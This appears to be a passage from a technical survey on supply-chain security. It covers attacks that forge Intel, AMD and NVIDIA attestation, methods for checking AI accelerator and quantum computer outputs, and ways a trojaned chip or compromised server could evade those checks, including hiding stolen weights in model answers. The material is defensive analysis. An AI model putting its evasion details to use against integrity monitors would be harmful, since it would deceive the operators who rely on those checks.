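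The researchers extracted an attestation key for Intel processors from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign reports for machines with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a report from a different computer, while their own workload ran unprotected. They did not have to break the GPU because, as they told SecurityWeek, trust in the GPU depends on the protected virtual machine, which they had forged.

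TEE.fail followed two other attacks in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked only on the older DDR4 memory. The Battering RAM module cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped build it.

DDRop, an attack from September 2026, tampers with memory instead of only observing it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an interposer costing under $200 that makes a memory module ignore selected writes, so the processor reads an old value as if it were current. The processor cannot detect this because the old value is correctly encrypted and the processor does not check whether it is the latest. On an Intel system, the researchers overwrote the launch measurement, the hash that a virtual machine uses to prove how it started, so a virtual machine under their control could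 pass as a trusted one. The attack was less powerful against AMD's protection.

### The flaws in AMD's start-up

A second group of attacks needs no hardware tools. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), from ETH Zurich, describes an attack on SEV-SNP, the system that protects virtual machines on AMD's EPYC server processors. AMD assumes that the hypervisor and most of the server's start-up code may be hostile. A security processor running AMD's own firmware is supposed to protect the customer from both, and one of its first tasks is to fill in a table that records who may use each block of memory.

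The motherboard maker's start-up code also configures the connections between the parts of the processor. The researchers altered that code so that some of the security processor's writes never reached the table, but the security processor continued as if the table were complete. The researchers could then read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation reports.

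This is the most serious of the attacks for supply-chain security because it fits the situation attestation is meant to handle. A dishonest board maker, or an intruder in its update system, could supply the altered code, and the attacker would then need only control of the hypervisor. Schlüter and colleagues informed AMD in August 2025, and The New Indian Express reported in 2026 that AMD had issued patches.

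The patches did not stop all such attacks. *BreakFAST*, also on XCA, describes a software attack that forged reports on two generations of EPYC processors and succeeded every time. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another, in which the security processor's start-up checks pass although important protections are missing. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the main attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the researchers copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose signed reports then described the harmless software.

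Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the start-up code, along with an attached device such as a graphics card. The team tested it on one EPYC 9135 and thinks two earlier generations may also be affected. AMD dates its firmware fix to 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers an update in December. Customers then have to wait for the server maker to release it, so the fix comes through the same supplier whose code an attacker would alter.

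| Attack | What the attacker needs | Effect on attestation | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the server's software | False Intel reports with a genuine key; NVIDIA's check passes without protection | Outside the threat model |
| DDRop | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | False launch measurement on Intel | Outside the threat model |
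| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and start-up code | Forged AMD reports | Patches |
| Mior | The same, and an attached device | Forged AMD reports | Firmware fix; server makers' update planned for December 2026 |

### What the manufacturers say about physical access

Intel and AMD repair flaws that software can exploit, but not those that need someone to open the server. After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) said that such physical attacks remained out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations, and AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack that requires access to the motherboard. Both companies took the same position on DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

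The position is defensible for a large cloud provider with guards, cameras and locked cages. It also reflects a technical limit, since Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors. But the position excludes many of the people who matter in a supply-chain attack, such as installers and repair technicians, who have permission to open the server and would need only brief access to carry out DDRop.

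An inspector who opens the server may find an interposer if it is still in place. A stolen key is worse, because the attacker can remove the device and go on signing false reports. An attacker can also buy a server, extract its key, and use it to sign false reports for a different computer that a customer is renting. Strict security in an honest provider's building does not protect a customer who has unknowingly connected to a computer elsewhere.

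Chuang and colleagues see two practical defences. A customer can require proof that the machine is in a known data centre, or accept reports only from individual processors listed as being in secure places. Some blockchain services, which often accept machines from strangers, are introducing both. The list depends on good records of where each processor went, so attestation does not remove the need for that paperwork. A company that owns its servers can make the list easily, and doing so is probably the cheapest improvement available.

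### Quantum control electronics

It is unclear whether any quantum control product offers attestation to its customers, though much of the necessary technology exists. The host computer that sends programs to the controller is usually an ordinary machine that can use measured boot with a TPM. Some FPGA families can sign a report of the configuration they have loaded. A pulse generator that uses such an FPGA can offer attestation to customers only if the maker also gives each unit a certified key, publishes reference values for its configurations and lets customers request reports. A laboratory choosing control electronics can ask for these three things in the contract.

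A decoder on a data-centre GPU could use the GPU's attestation, but the encryption that goes with confidential computing might be too slow. It adds 12 microseconds to each job, about three times the round trip reported for NVIDIA's NVQLink connection. That delay would be too long for superconducting machines but would hardly matter for the much slower trapped-ion machines. The wider forms of attestation that Nertney and Gilson describe might let an operator check a decoder's firmware without encrypting its traffic.

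Attestation covers only the parts of a quantum computer that run code, so it doesn't cover the cables and attenuators. Pulse settings have no fixed reference value. A signed hash could confirm that the controller loaded the settings the calibration software sent, but not that those settings rotate the qubits by the right angle.

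## Checking the computations of AI accelerators

A signed firmware report does not reveal a circuit that swaps weights inside the chip, but checking the chip's outputs can. Because this check does not depend on what caused the error, it can also expose altered firmware or a flipped bit in memory. Operators of large AI clusters already check some of their arithmetic because chips with ordinary defects also produce wrong results. However, most of their methods rely on the assumption that nobody is trying to evade them.

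### Chips that make mistakes by accident

Until two reports changed their view in 2021, engineers regarded silent data corruption, in which hardware gives a wrong result without an error signal, as very rare and blamed most cases on radiation. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how files went missing from a database at Facebook, now Meta. The software calculated the size of each file before decompressing it, and one machine sometimes got 0, so the software skipped the file. The engineers traced the fault to a single processor core that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156 (the correct answer, rounded down), although it calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly.

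Tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines found hundreds of faulty processors. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google.

More recent figures include AI accelerators. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1 in 1,000 of Google's chips silently produces wrong results. The median defective accelerator did so about once in 1,100 hours of checking. At those rates, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would contain about ten defective ones and produce a silent error every four or five days.

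Reports from training runs are broadly consistent with this estimate. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and that Google expected an event every week or two while training Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or about one every eight days for 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure.

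### Defects that behave like trojans

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Many gave wrong results only for certain operations, number formats or ranges of input values. When the researchers replayed the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal. About 40 per cent of the faults appeared roughly a year after the GPU went into service.

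A trojan with a rare trigger or a slow counter would therefore not look unusual among these GPUs. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective devices. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, on eight faulty GPUs that had passed screening before they went into service, and found only two of the faults. A trojan designed to pass such tests should pass at least as often as an accidental defect.

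Operators also rarely investigate faulty chips thoroughly, so they could discard a sabotaged chip without noticing the sabotage. According to Mitra and colleagues, Google sends fewer than 10 per cent of the defective chips it detects back to their makers for analysis. In 36 per cent of those cases, the maker could not reproduce the problem.

### Checksums on matrix products

Most of an accelerator's work is matrix multiplication, which takes little computation to check. For example, if A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], written row by row, their product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its columns add up to 62 and 72.

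The checker can calculate the same two sums without the product. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying [4, 6] by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second column adds up to 80 and the check fails. A similar calculation for the rows gives 41 and 93, but the second row now adds up to 101. The error must therefore be in the second row and second column, and subtracting 8 corrects it.

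Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while multiplying one row of sums by a matrix takes about 17 million. In practice, the check adds more to the running time than these counts imply because it also has to read the matrices from memory. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) points out that memory already limits the speed of running language models, and that engineers would have to build the checks into many separate GPU routines. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites an average slowdown of 8.89 per cent for one GPU routine with built-in checksums.

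Rounding makes the check less sensitive. Training often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that, between 256 and 512, can represent only even numbers. The two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the checker must tolerate some difference. Lei and colleagues reduced the problem by adding up the checksum inside the GPU's matrix units, which hold their running totals in 32 bits before rounding them. They injected errors of different sizes, measured as multiples of the typical rounding difference in the 32-bit sums.

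| Size of injected error | Detected with 16-bit sums | Detected with 32-bit sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Their system, AEGIS, repeats a suspicious calculation and reports a fault only if the two results differ. Training already calculates some values twice to save memory, so AEGIS also compares short fingerprints of those two results. In ten training runs on each of the eight faulty GPUs, AEGIS detected all eight. Checking every matrix multiplication slowed training by an average of 2.35 per cent. In production, the researchers checked only a sample, which slowed training by 0.86 per cent. They know of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed, whose error occurred in a part of the model that the system did not cover.

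### Why a compromised chip can pass its own checks

These methods work well against accidental faults, but an attacker can defeat them in several ways, such as by making changes that cancel out. If a trojan adds 8 to two entries of the product [[19, 22], [43, 50]] and subtracts 8 from the other two to give [[27, 14], [35, 58]], all four entries are wrong but every row and column still has the correct sum. A random fault would almost never produce this pattern, but the trojan would produce it every time.

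The attacker may not need to forge a sum. Suppose a trojan replaces the 8 in B with 9 whenever the chip reads it, much as Warnecke and colleagues' trojan swaps weights. The second column of the product becomes 24 and 54, which add to 78. If the same chip calculates the expected sum, it also uses the 9 and gets 4 × 6 + 6 × 9 = 78. The check passes because it tests the multiplication but not whether the chip read B correctly.

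Repeating a calculation on the same chip has a similar weakness, because a trojan that responds to the data would make the same change both times. Every fault that Lei and colleagues observed was erratic, so running the calculation again could give a different answer. The repeats in AEGIS appear to run on the GPU under suspicion, and comparisons between repeated calculations accounted for 12 of its 18 detections. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues run every training operation twice, with an overhead of 3 to 14 per cent compared with unprotected training. Their system reuses the recomputation that training already does, so it probably has the same weakness.

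Methods that save time by ignoring harmless errors also help an attacker. *ReaLM* (2025) adjusts its error detection to how well a language model tolerates errors, and *Not All Errors Are Equal* proposes protecting only selected layers. Both approaches suit random faults, but an attacker who knows the rules can keep each change small or choose an unprotected layer.

A compromised chip can calculate its own checksum, but the result is not evidence that the chip is sound. The checker needs to get at least the expected sums from a source other than the chip.

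### Freivalds' random check

A method named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds replaces the predictable sums with random ones. It works in four steps:

1. The accelerator delivers its claimed product C, and the checker stores a copy that the accelerator cannot change.
2. The checker draws a secret random number for each row of C. Together, these numbers form a vector r.
3. Outside the accelerator, the checker calculates rA, multiplies the result by B, and separately calculates rC.
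4. If the two results differ, the product is wrong.

In the example, let r = [3, 5]. Then rA = [18, 26] and (rA)B = [272, 316]. Multiplying r by the forged product [[27, 14], [35, 58]] gives [256, 332], so the forgery fails the check. The ordinary column check uses r = [1, 1], which the attacker knows in advance. When r is random, this forgery passes only if the two entries of r are equal.

*Maverick* (2026) gives the general rule for exact integer arithmetic modulo a prime p. The check always accepts a correct product and accepts a wrong one with probability at most 1/p. For p = 2^31 − 1, this bound is about 1 in 2.1 billion, and a second independent check lowers it to about 1 in 4.6 × 10^18. The bound holds for every error, including one an attacker chose carefully.

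The attacker must not know r before delivering C. An attacker who knew the numbers would be 3 and 5 could make the chip add 5 to the 19 and subtract 3 from the 43, and the result would still be 3 × 24 + 5 × 40 = 272. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore fixes the claimed product before drawing the random numbers, and runs the check in a protected verifier instead of on the GPU.

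The check saves a lot of work when both matrices are large, but not when a language model writes text for one user. Each step then multiplies a weight matrix by a single column of numbers, and the check takes as much work as recalculating the result. *Slalom* (2018) avoids this problem by having the checker calculate rW once in advance, which works because the weights, W, do not change. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, each later check takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 17 million.

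However, the checker has to reuse the same secret numbers. *Slalom* shows that the chance of missing an error grows at most in proportion to the number of uses. After a billion uses with the 31-bit prime, the upper limit on that chance is about 47 per cent, which makes the guarantee almost worthless. With two independent vectors, the limit is about 1 in 5 billion.

A checker that calculates rW in advance, outside the accelerator and from weights that match the published hash, also detects the weight swap that defeats a chip's own checksum. It would likewise detect weights that a compromised network processor had rewritten in the GPU's memory, as in Eclypsium's demonstration.

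Freivalds' check covers only matrix multiplication. The HAMLOCK trojan adds a large amount to one answer's score, and if it does so after the last checked multiplication, the check still passes. The checker therefore has to calculate the remaining steps itself, including the final choice of answer. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) uses a different mathematical proof that also covers the rounding after each multiplication.

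The error limit also depends on exact arithmetic, so it suits models with weights rounded to whole numbers. Floating-point results need a tolerance, and an attacker can hide small changes within it. Finally, the checker has to be trustworthy. It usually runs on the server's main processor, whose protected mode has its own weaknesses, but an attacker would then have to compromise two different chips.

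### Replaying work on other machines

Another approach repeats the whole calculation on a different machine. SDCHunter, a system by Zheng and colleagues, does this when a training run behaves unexpectedly, for example when its error suddenly jumps. It splits the cluster in half and gives both halves the same data. The halves should produce identical results, so the system compares hashes of the data that passes between stages of the model. Once it has found the suspect group of GPUs, it compares that group with a healthy group, layer by layer, until it finds the faulty device.

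SDCHunter caught all the confirmed defective GPUs in a test on real cases. It also caught 91 per cent of artificial faults, compared with 16 per cent for monitoring the training error alone. The overhead stayed below 4 per cent, and the replay located the faulty group in fewer than 100 training steps.

An attacker could evade SDCHunter in two ways. The system starts only after someone notices a problem, so a payload that causes no visible disturbance would never trigger a replay. Its comparison also needs at least one healthy copy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot resolve cases where every copy is wrong in the same way, but they consider this unlikely because defects are rare and independent. A trojan that a factory has added to every chip is neither rare nor independent.

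Using chips from different companies would solve the second problem unless the attacker had compromised both companies' products, but such comparisons are less precise. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta has trained tens of models on both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, with final training errors that agreed to within 0.3 per cent. This agreement is reassuring about general quality, but a backdoor that changed a few answers would not visibly change such an average. The two companies also share suppliers, including TSMC, which makes leading chips for both. An attacker there could alter both products, but would have to design a separate trojan for each.

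### Verifying a language model's answers

A customer can check a language model's answer by running the same question through the same model on a trusted machine. The two answers may differ even if neither machine is faulty, partly because language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability. The customer can remove this source of difference by using the same seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers.

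Rounding is the other reason, because it makes a total depend slightly on the order of the additions. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order often depends on how many requests the server is handling at once, the type of GPU and the software version. Researchers have tried both removing these differences and tolerating them.

*EigenAI* (2026) fixes the order of operations so that the same model, type of GPU, prompt and seed always give the same output. A checker can then settle a dispute by checking whether the two outputs match. Fixing the order can slow the GPU because it prevents some work from running in parallel. *LLM-42* (2026) therefore lets the model generate text at full speed and uses the same model to verify the text afterwards. The order may be easier to fix in training, where Zheng and colleagues found that doing so changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent.

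Exact matching has a disadvantage against supply-chain attacks because it normally requires the same type of GPU on both sides, and two GPUs of the same type may contain the same trojan. A different type of GPU provides an independent check, but the comparison must then allow for rounding differences.

*DiFR* allows for rounding differences between machines and compares the words a server returns with those that a trusted copy of the model would choose from the same seed. Suppose the model gives the next word a 60 per cent chance of being "hospital" and a 40 per cent chance of being "home". The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and chooses "hospital" if it is below 0.6. If the number is 0.3, a machine that calculates the chance as 60.01 per cent will also choose "hospital". Rounding can change the word only if the number is extremely close to 0.6, so it cannot explain why a server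 would return "home" for a draw of 0.3.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on catching servers that hide stolen weights in a model's answers, tested how often such differences arise by sending thousands of requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's service. The differences occurred at only a small number of word positions.

An attacker can still choose between words at these positions without exposing the tampering. If a 500-word answer contains five such positions with two possible words each, the attacker can choose among 32 versions. That is enough to leak five bits of information, but rarely enough to change "go to hospital" to "stay at home". Program code is more of a concern because one changed word can matter more.

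A check that compares each step and allows for rounding might miss the backdoor in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, which relies on tiny rounding differences. Comparing final answers would expose it, but only for a question that contains the trigger.

### How many answers to check

Replaying every answer would roughly double the computing cost, so an operator would probably replay a sample. If the operator checks a share f of all answers and an attacker has altered k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

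1 − (1 − f)^k

The following table assumes that the second machine is sound and that the comparison recognises every altered answer.

| Altered answers | 0.1% checked | 1% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |

Suppose a backdoor alters one answer in a billion and a service gives a billion answers a day. An operator who replays 1 per cent of the answers on a second machine has a 1 per cent chance of catching the backdoor each day, a 63 per cent chance within 100 days and a 95 per cent chance within about 300 days. The replays need about 1 per cent more computing power, and could need less because the second machine already has the full text and can process many words at once.

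Testing before the service opens is much less likely to find the backdoor. A million test questions would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one whose answer the backdoor alters, and the chance would be even lower if the trigger is a phrase that only the attacker knows. The operator therefore has to sample real traffic.

A trojan might also recognise a test and stay inactive. Standard diagnostic programs are easy to recognise because they run the same operations on the same kinds of numbers each time. Monitoring can hide even accidental faults. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring code to two defective GPUs, the GPUs made fewer errors, probably because the extra code changed the timing. To keep a trojan from recognising a check, the operator can save the inputs and seeds for all answers and choose which ones to replay only after the accelerator has finished.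 This works as long as the choice is random and an attacker cannot predict it.

Sampling is weakest against an attacker who wants to alter one answer for one customer. An operator who checks 1 per cent of answers will miss that answer 99 times out of 100. For the few decisions where one wrong answer would do serious harm, the operator can replay everything on another company's hardware at twice the cost. Freivalds' check needs little enough computation in principle to cover every matrix product, but current GPU software would need substantial changes to support it.

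If a sample exposes a wrong answer, the operator should save the input and, before anyone replaces the chip, run that input many times on both the suspect chip and a sound one to see whether the error repeats.

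## Checking the computations of quantum computers

An operator who doubts an AI accelerator can run the same input on a second chip and compare the answers. This is harder with quantum computers because each run of a program, called a shot, ends in a random reading. The result is the distribution of readings over many shots, and even two machines that work correctly almost never produce exactly the same distribution. If a qubit should read 1 in 50 per cent of shots, detecting a shift to 51 per cent with reasonable confidence takes about 22,500 shots.

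Running more shots does not help with drift, which shifts the distribution of results from day to day. Ordinary computers also cannot calculate the right answer to most large quantum programs. A few problems have answers that are easy to check. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them together. Most simulations of molecules and materials cannot be checked this easily, so customers have to look for tampering in other ways.

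### Canary circuits

A canary circuit is a test computation with a known answer, mixed in among real ones. Suppose a sound machine gets a canary wrong in 5 per cent of shots and tampering raises this to 8 per cent. With N shots, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by

√(0.05 × 0.95 / N)

The z-score is the observed rise divided by this amount. A score of 3 is a common threshold for an alarm.

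| Shots | Typical random variation | z-score of a rise from 5% to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 percentage points | 1.4 |
| 4,096 | 0.34 percentage points | 8.8 |
| 163,840 (40 canaries of 4,096 shots) | 0.054 percentage points | 56 |

*Trinetra.Q* (Sipani, 2026) uses this kind of pooling to look for a malicious program in a quantum computer's control software. A simpler check flags a circuit only if the distance between its expected and measured distributions exceeds a fixed tolerance, here 0.10. In a simulation with 40 canaries, tampering at a strength of 3 per cent produced a distance of at most 0.095, so the simpler check missed it. The pooled test gave a z-score of 48.9.

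Pooling accounts for only part of this advantage. As the table shows, one canary of 4,096 shots would be enough if the operator compared its error rate with the normal rate for that canary instead of applying a wide tolerance. The wide tolerance allows for drift, but the z-score accounts only for random variation. If a machine's normal error rate drifted from 5 to 6 per cent after calibration, the pooled z-score would be about 19 with no attacker involved. Sipani's runs without tampering gave scores near 0, but an operator would need to repeat them over weeks to choose a sensible threshold.

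Sipani also ran canaries on three of IBM's Heron processors and altered the results afterwards. On the two quieter machines, tampering of 1 to 5 per cent gave z-scores between 25.7 and 142.8, but the fixed-tolerance check missed all of it. On the third, ordinary errors were so close to the tolerance that this check raised false alarms.

The canary test is one of five detectors in Trinetra.Q.

| Detector | What it compares with normal operation | Result | Evidence |
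|---|---|---|---|
| Syndrome | How often each error check fires, how many fire together, and how often a syndrome repeats | Detected all four kinds of tampering tried | Syndromes from three real machines, altered afterwards |
| Decoder confidence | Share of syndromes with two almost equally likely explanations | z = 5.8 with tampering in 5% of shots, 2.3 with 2% | Simulation |
| Output | A program's results beside those of a matched, harmless run | Interference raised the corrupted share from 0.25% to 18.9% | Simulation |
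| Canary | Pooled errors of circuits with known answers | z = 48.9 at a strength of 3% | Simulation, and real results altered afterwards |
| Compilation | Results of a reference run and a later run of the same circuit | No separate figure | – |

The syndrome detector would not reveal false decoder priors, which leave the syndromes unchanged and which PriorGuard is meant to catch.

The canary test fails if the attacker can recognise the canaries and leave them alone. In Sipani's model, the test still worked when the attacker recognised up to about 90 per cent of them, but failed at close to 99 per cent. An attacker in the control software can read every gate, and so may be able to recognise that many. Canaries need known answers, so they are usually circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate, and the attacker can look for such circuits. A customer could make a canary by copying the gate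 layout of a real program and changing only the angles, but the angles might still reveal it.

Sipani, an independent researcher working alone, never installed a malicious program in a real control system. The detectors also need a calibration period without tampering. If someone altered a machine before delivery and the alteration was always active, its effects would become part of the baseline.

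### Telling drift from tampering

A failed canary shows that a machine has changed but not why. *Distinguishing Coherent Crosstalk from Calibration Drift via Pauli-Transfer Signatures* (Shubha and Farheen, 2026) separates two causes that can reduce a gate's fidelity by the same amount. One is drift that rotates a single qubit too far. The other is an unwanted interaction that makes one qubit's rotation depend on its neighbour's state.

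Suppose a measurement of a qubit should always give +1. An interaction of strength λ, in radians, lowers the average result to cos λ and creates a correlation of size sin λ between the qubit and its neighbour. For λ = 0.13, the average falls by less than 1 per cent, but the correlation rises from 0 to 0.13. Shubha and Farheen prove that single-qubit rotation errors of any size cannot create such a correlation. Energy loss from the qubits can create a small one, so the test compares each correlation with its value during calibration.

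The defender prepares the qubits in random states, measures them along random axes, and estimates 243 numbers for a group of three qubits. The test raises an alarm if any of these numbers is too far from its normal value. In simulation, the test reliably detected interactions of about 0.13 radians with 16,384 random settings, and halving that limit would take about four times as many settings. An interaction just below the limit could still add up to about a quarter turn if it acted in the same direction during 12 gates, and a measurement that should have a certain result would then give either result with about equal probability.

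The test has not been run on a real quantum computer. In one simulation with drift that changed slowly over time, the false alarm rate rose to 10 per cent, above the target of 5 per cent. An attacker can also hide a small interaction between qubits within the natural fluctuations of an existing one. A clear alarm does not prove intent, because poor isolation between qubits can cause the same correlation.

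The largest gap for supply-chain security is tampering that this test would classify as drift. For example, an altered pulse generator that makes every pulse slightly too strong rotates single qubits too far.

### Reproducible programs and records of each stage

Tampering can also happen before a program reaches the quantum computer, for example in the transpiler, the compiler that fits a circuit to a particular processor. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) note in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* that transpilers can currently give different output for the same input. A customer therefore cannot easily tell a tampered circuit from ordinary variation.

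Very small changes to a transpiled circuit can lead to wrong results. An attacker can make such changes without access to the provider's systems, and can use the target machine's published error rates to choose the most harmful ones. A tampered transpiler can also hide stolen data in the circuit. On a 127-qubit machine, the choice of physical qubits alone can encode up to 88 bytes, enough for some private encryption keys.

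Méndez Veiga and Hänggi's remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source and tool versions always produce exactly the same file. Two people can then transpile the circuit on separate computers and compare the files bit by bit. The proposal includes changes to Qiskit, IBM's programming toolkit, that would make this possible.

A match shows that nobody altered the circuit on only one of the computers. If both computers use the same tampered version of Qiskit, the files will still match, so someone also has to check the tools. The guarantee covers the file only until the customer submits it. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi exclude the provider's software that turns gates into pulses, so a compromised controller could play the wrong pulses for a reproducible circuit.

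*QCIVET* (Yeniaras and Karimov, 2026) adds a check on what happens after submission, for programs that alternate between ordinary and quantum stages. It links the records of the stages in a chain of hashes, much as measured boot does, so changing one record invalidates every later hash. Someone could still rewrite the whole chain consistently, so the system can also deposit a hash with an outside party, such as a timestamping service.

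Like a GPU's attestation report, the hashes cover digital files but not the physical process that follows. QCIVET therefore also measures the output of each quantum stage and compares it with limits the developer set in advance. A substitute circuit that got only the longitude of a qubit's arrow wrong would pass the usual measurement, but measuring along other axes would expose it. On IBM's ibm_fez machine, a substitute of this type deviated by 1.420, close to the 1.401 that theory predicted.

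The limits must be wide enough for drift but narrow enough to catch an attack. *QML-PipeGuard* (2026), which describes a similar check for quantum machine learning, measured a drift of at most 0.067 on ibm_fez. Any limit between that and about 0.289 would have separated drift from the attacks the paper considers, and the researchers chose 0.15. However, they measured the drift at three points within one 30-second job, so drift over a day could be much larger.

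### Identifying a processor by its errors

A customer who pays for one quantum computer may receive results from another. A provider with a long queue or a dishonest reseller could send the job to a cheaper machine. Quantum processors differ in their errors, partly because of tiny manufacturing defects that nobody can copy exactly. Researchers have tried to use these errors as fingerprints to identify processors.

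QuPUF, an early proposal by Phalak and colleagues, uses dedicated test circuits to measure each processor's readout bias and how quickly its qubits lose their information. *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026) uses four dedicated experiments. *Detecting Fraudulent Services on Quantum Cloud Platforms via Dynamic Fingerprinting* (2024) found that error rates stay fairly stable between calibrations, but that larger machines need many more test circuits. Dedicated tests take up expensive machine time. A dishonest provider may also recognise them, run them on the promised machine and send the real work elsewhere.

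Mutolo, Dubourg and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes*, identify quantum computers without separate tests by using the syndromes that error correction already produces. They trained a small neural network on about 540,000 shots from five IBM machines. It identified the machine from a single shot about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. A vote among its guesses over 500 shots was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

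A small advantage per shot is enough to identify the right machine because it accumulates over many shots. Suppose each shot points to the right machine 30 per cent of the time and to each of the other four 17.5 per cent of the time. After 500 shots, the right machine has about 150 votes and each of the others about 88. That lead is about four times its standard deviation.

The fingerprints lasted for several days. Accuracy did not noticeably decline over four days, although IBM recalibrated the machines during that time. In a harder test that used only 40 shots and compared fewer machines, a network trained on the first two days was right 72 to 89 per cent of the time on day 10, depending on the error-correcting code.

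A fingerprint match is evidence of which processor ran the program, but not that the program ran correctly. A fingerprint that still matches after recalibration has to tolerate changes in the pulses, so a slightly altered pulse generator would probably pass. The customer also needs a period of trusted access to record the fingerprint, and any alteration already present then would become part of it.

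A provider might also forge the syndromes. Pirnay and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the results of simple single-qubit circuits, which let them forge fingerprints that relied on those circuits. Mutolo and colleagues expect real error syndromes to be harder to imitate because the noise in a quantum computer depends on its history, but they have not proved this.

### Trap qubits

Canaries and fingerprints both fail if an attacker can tell a test from real work. Verified blind quantum computation hides the difference by the laws of physics. It uses a form of quantum computing in which the provider prepares a grid of entangled qubits and measures them one by one at angles that depend on the program. In one version, the customer has a small device that prepares single qubits and a quantum link to the provider:

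1. The customer prepares each qubit at a secret angle θ, one of the eight multiples of 45 degrees, and sends it to the provider.
2. The provider entangles neighbouring qubits in the grid.
3. For each qubit, the customer calculates the angle φ that the program needs, chooses a secret random bit r, and tells the provider to measure at φ + θ + 180r degrees.
4. The provider measures the qubit and returns 0 or 1. If r is 1, the customer flips the reading.

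If φ is 45, θ is 90 and r is 1, the provider receives the angle 315. The provider would be equally likely to receive 315 for any other program, because θ is random.

In some rounds, the customer runs a test instead of the program. Half of the qubits, arranged like the squares of one colour on a chessboard, start as plain 0s and 1s. These "dummies" do not become entangled with their neighbours, so each of the other qubits is an isolated trap whose correct measurement result the customer knows. The customer chooses the colour and the order of the rounds at random. The provider's equipment cannot distinguish a test from a real computation, so a compromised controller cannot operate correctly during tests and tamper only with real computations.

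The customer rejects the result if too many tests fail, and otherwise takes the majority answer from the real rounds. An attacker has to spoil at least half of the real rounds to change that answer. Without knowing which rounds are real, the attacker also spoils about half of the tests, and the trap falls on an affected qubit in at least half of those, so at least a quarter of the tests fail. If the program always gives the same answer on a perfect machine, the share of tests that fail from ordinary noise must stay below 25 per cent. For programs that are wrong up to a third of the time even on a perfect machine, it must stay below 12.5 per cent.

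This is the strongest guarantee available for a quantum computation. The chance of accepting a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of rounds, regardless of which part of the provider's machine someone has altered. A saboteur can still make every run fail, leaving the customer with no answer. The customer's own device also has to work correctly and keep the angles secret, so the supply-chain risk remains, but in a much smaller device.

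Repeating the computation matters as much as the traps. *Where to Hide the Traps* (Mohamed and Al-Kuwari, 2026) shows that a single real round among many tests gives much weaker protection against an attacker who spoils only one round. With 99 tests and one real round, an attacker who picks a round at random hits the real one 1 time in 100, and then no test fails. The paper also shows that some qubits cannot affect the answer. In one grid of 845 qubits, only 49 could affect a given output qubit, and placing the trap among those 49 cut the number of tests by a factor of about 17. This saving applies to schemes with only a few traps per round, not to chessboard tests, which already place traps on half the grid.

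### What verification costs

van Dam, van Hooft and Wehner (2026), in *Optimizing Resource Costs*, worked out how many rounds a customer needs. For programs with the 12.5 per cent limit, the number is roughly

n = (11.6 × ln(1/ε) + 16.3) / (0.125 − f)²

where ε is the security error the customer will tolerate and f is the share of tests that fail because of noise. The formula is accurate to within about 16 per cent. For ε = 1 in 10,000, it gives the following figures.

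| Tests that fail because of noise | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7,900 |
| 5% | 21,900 |
| 10% | 197,000 |

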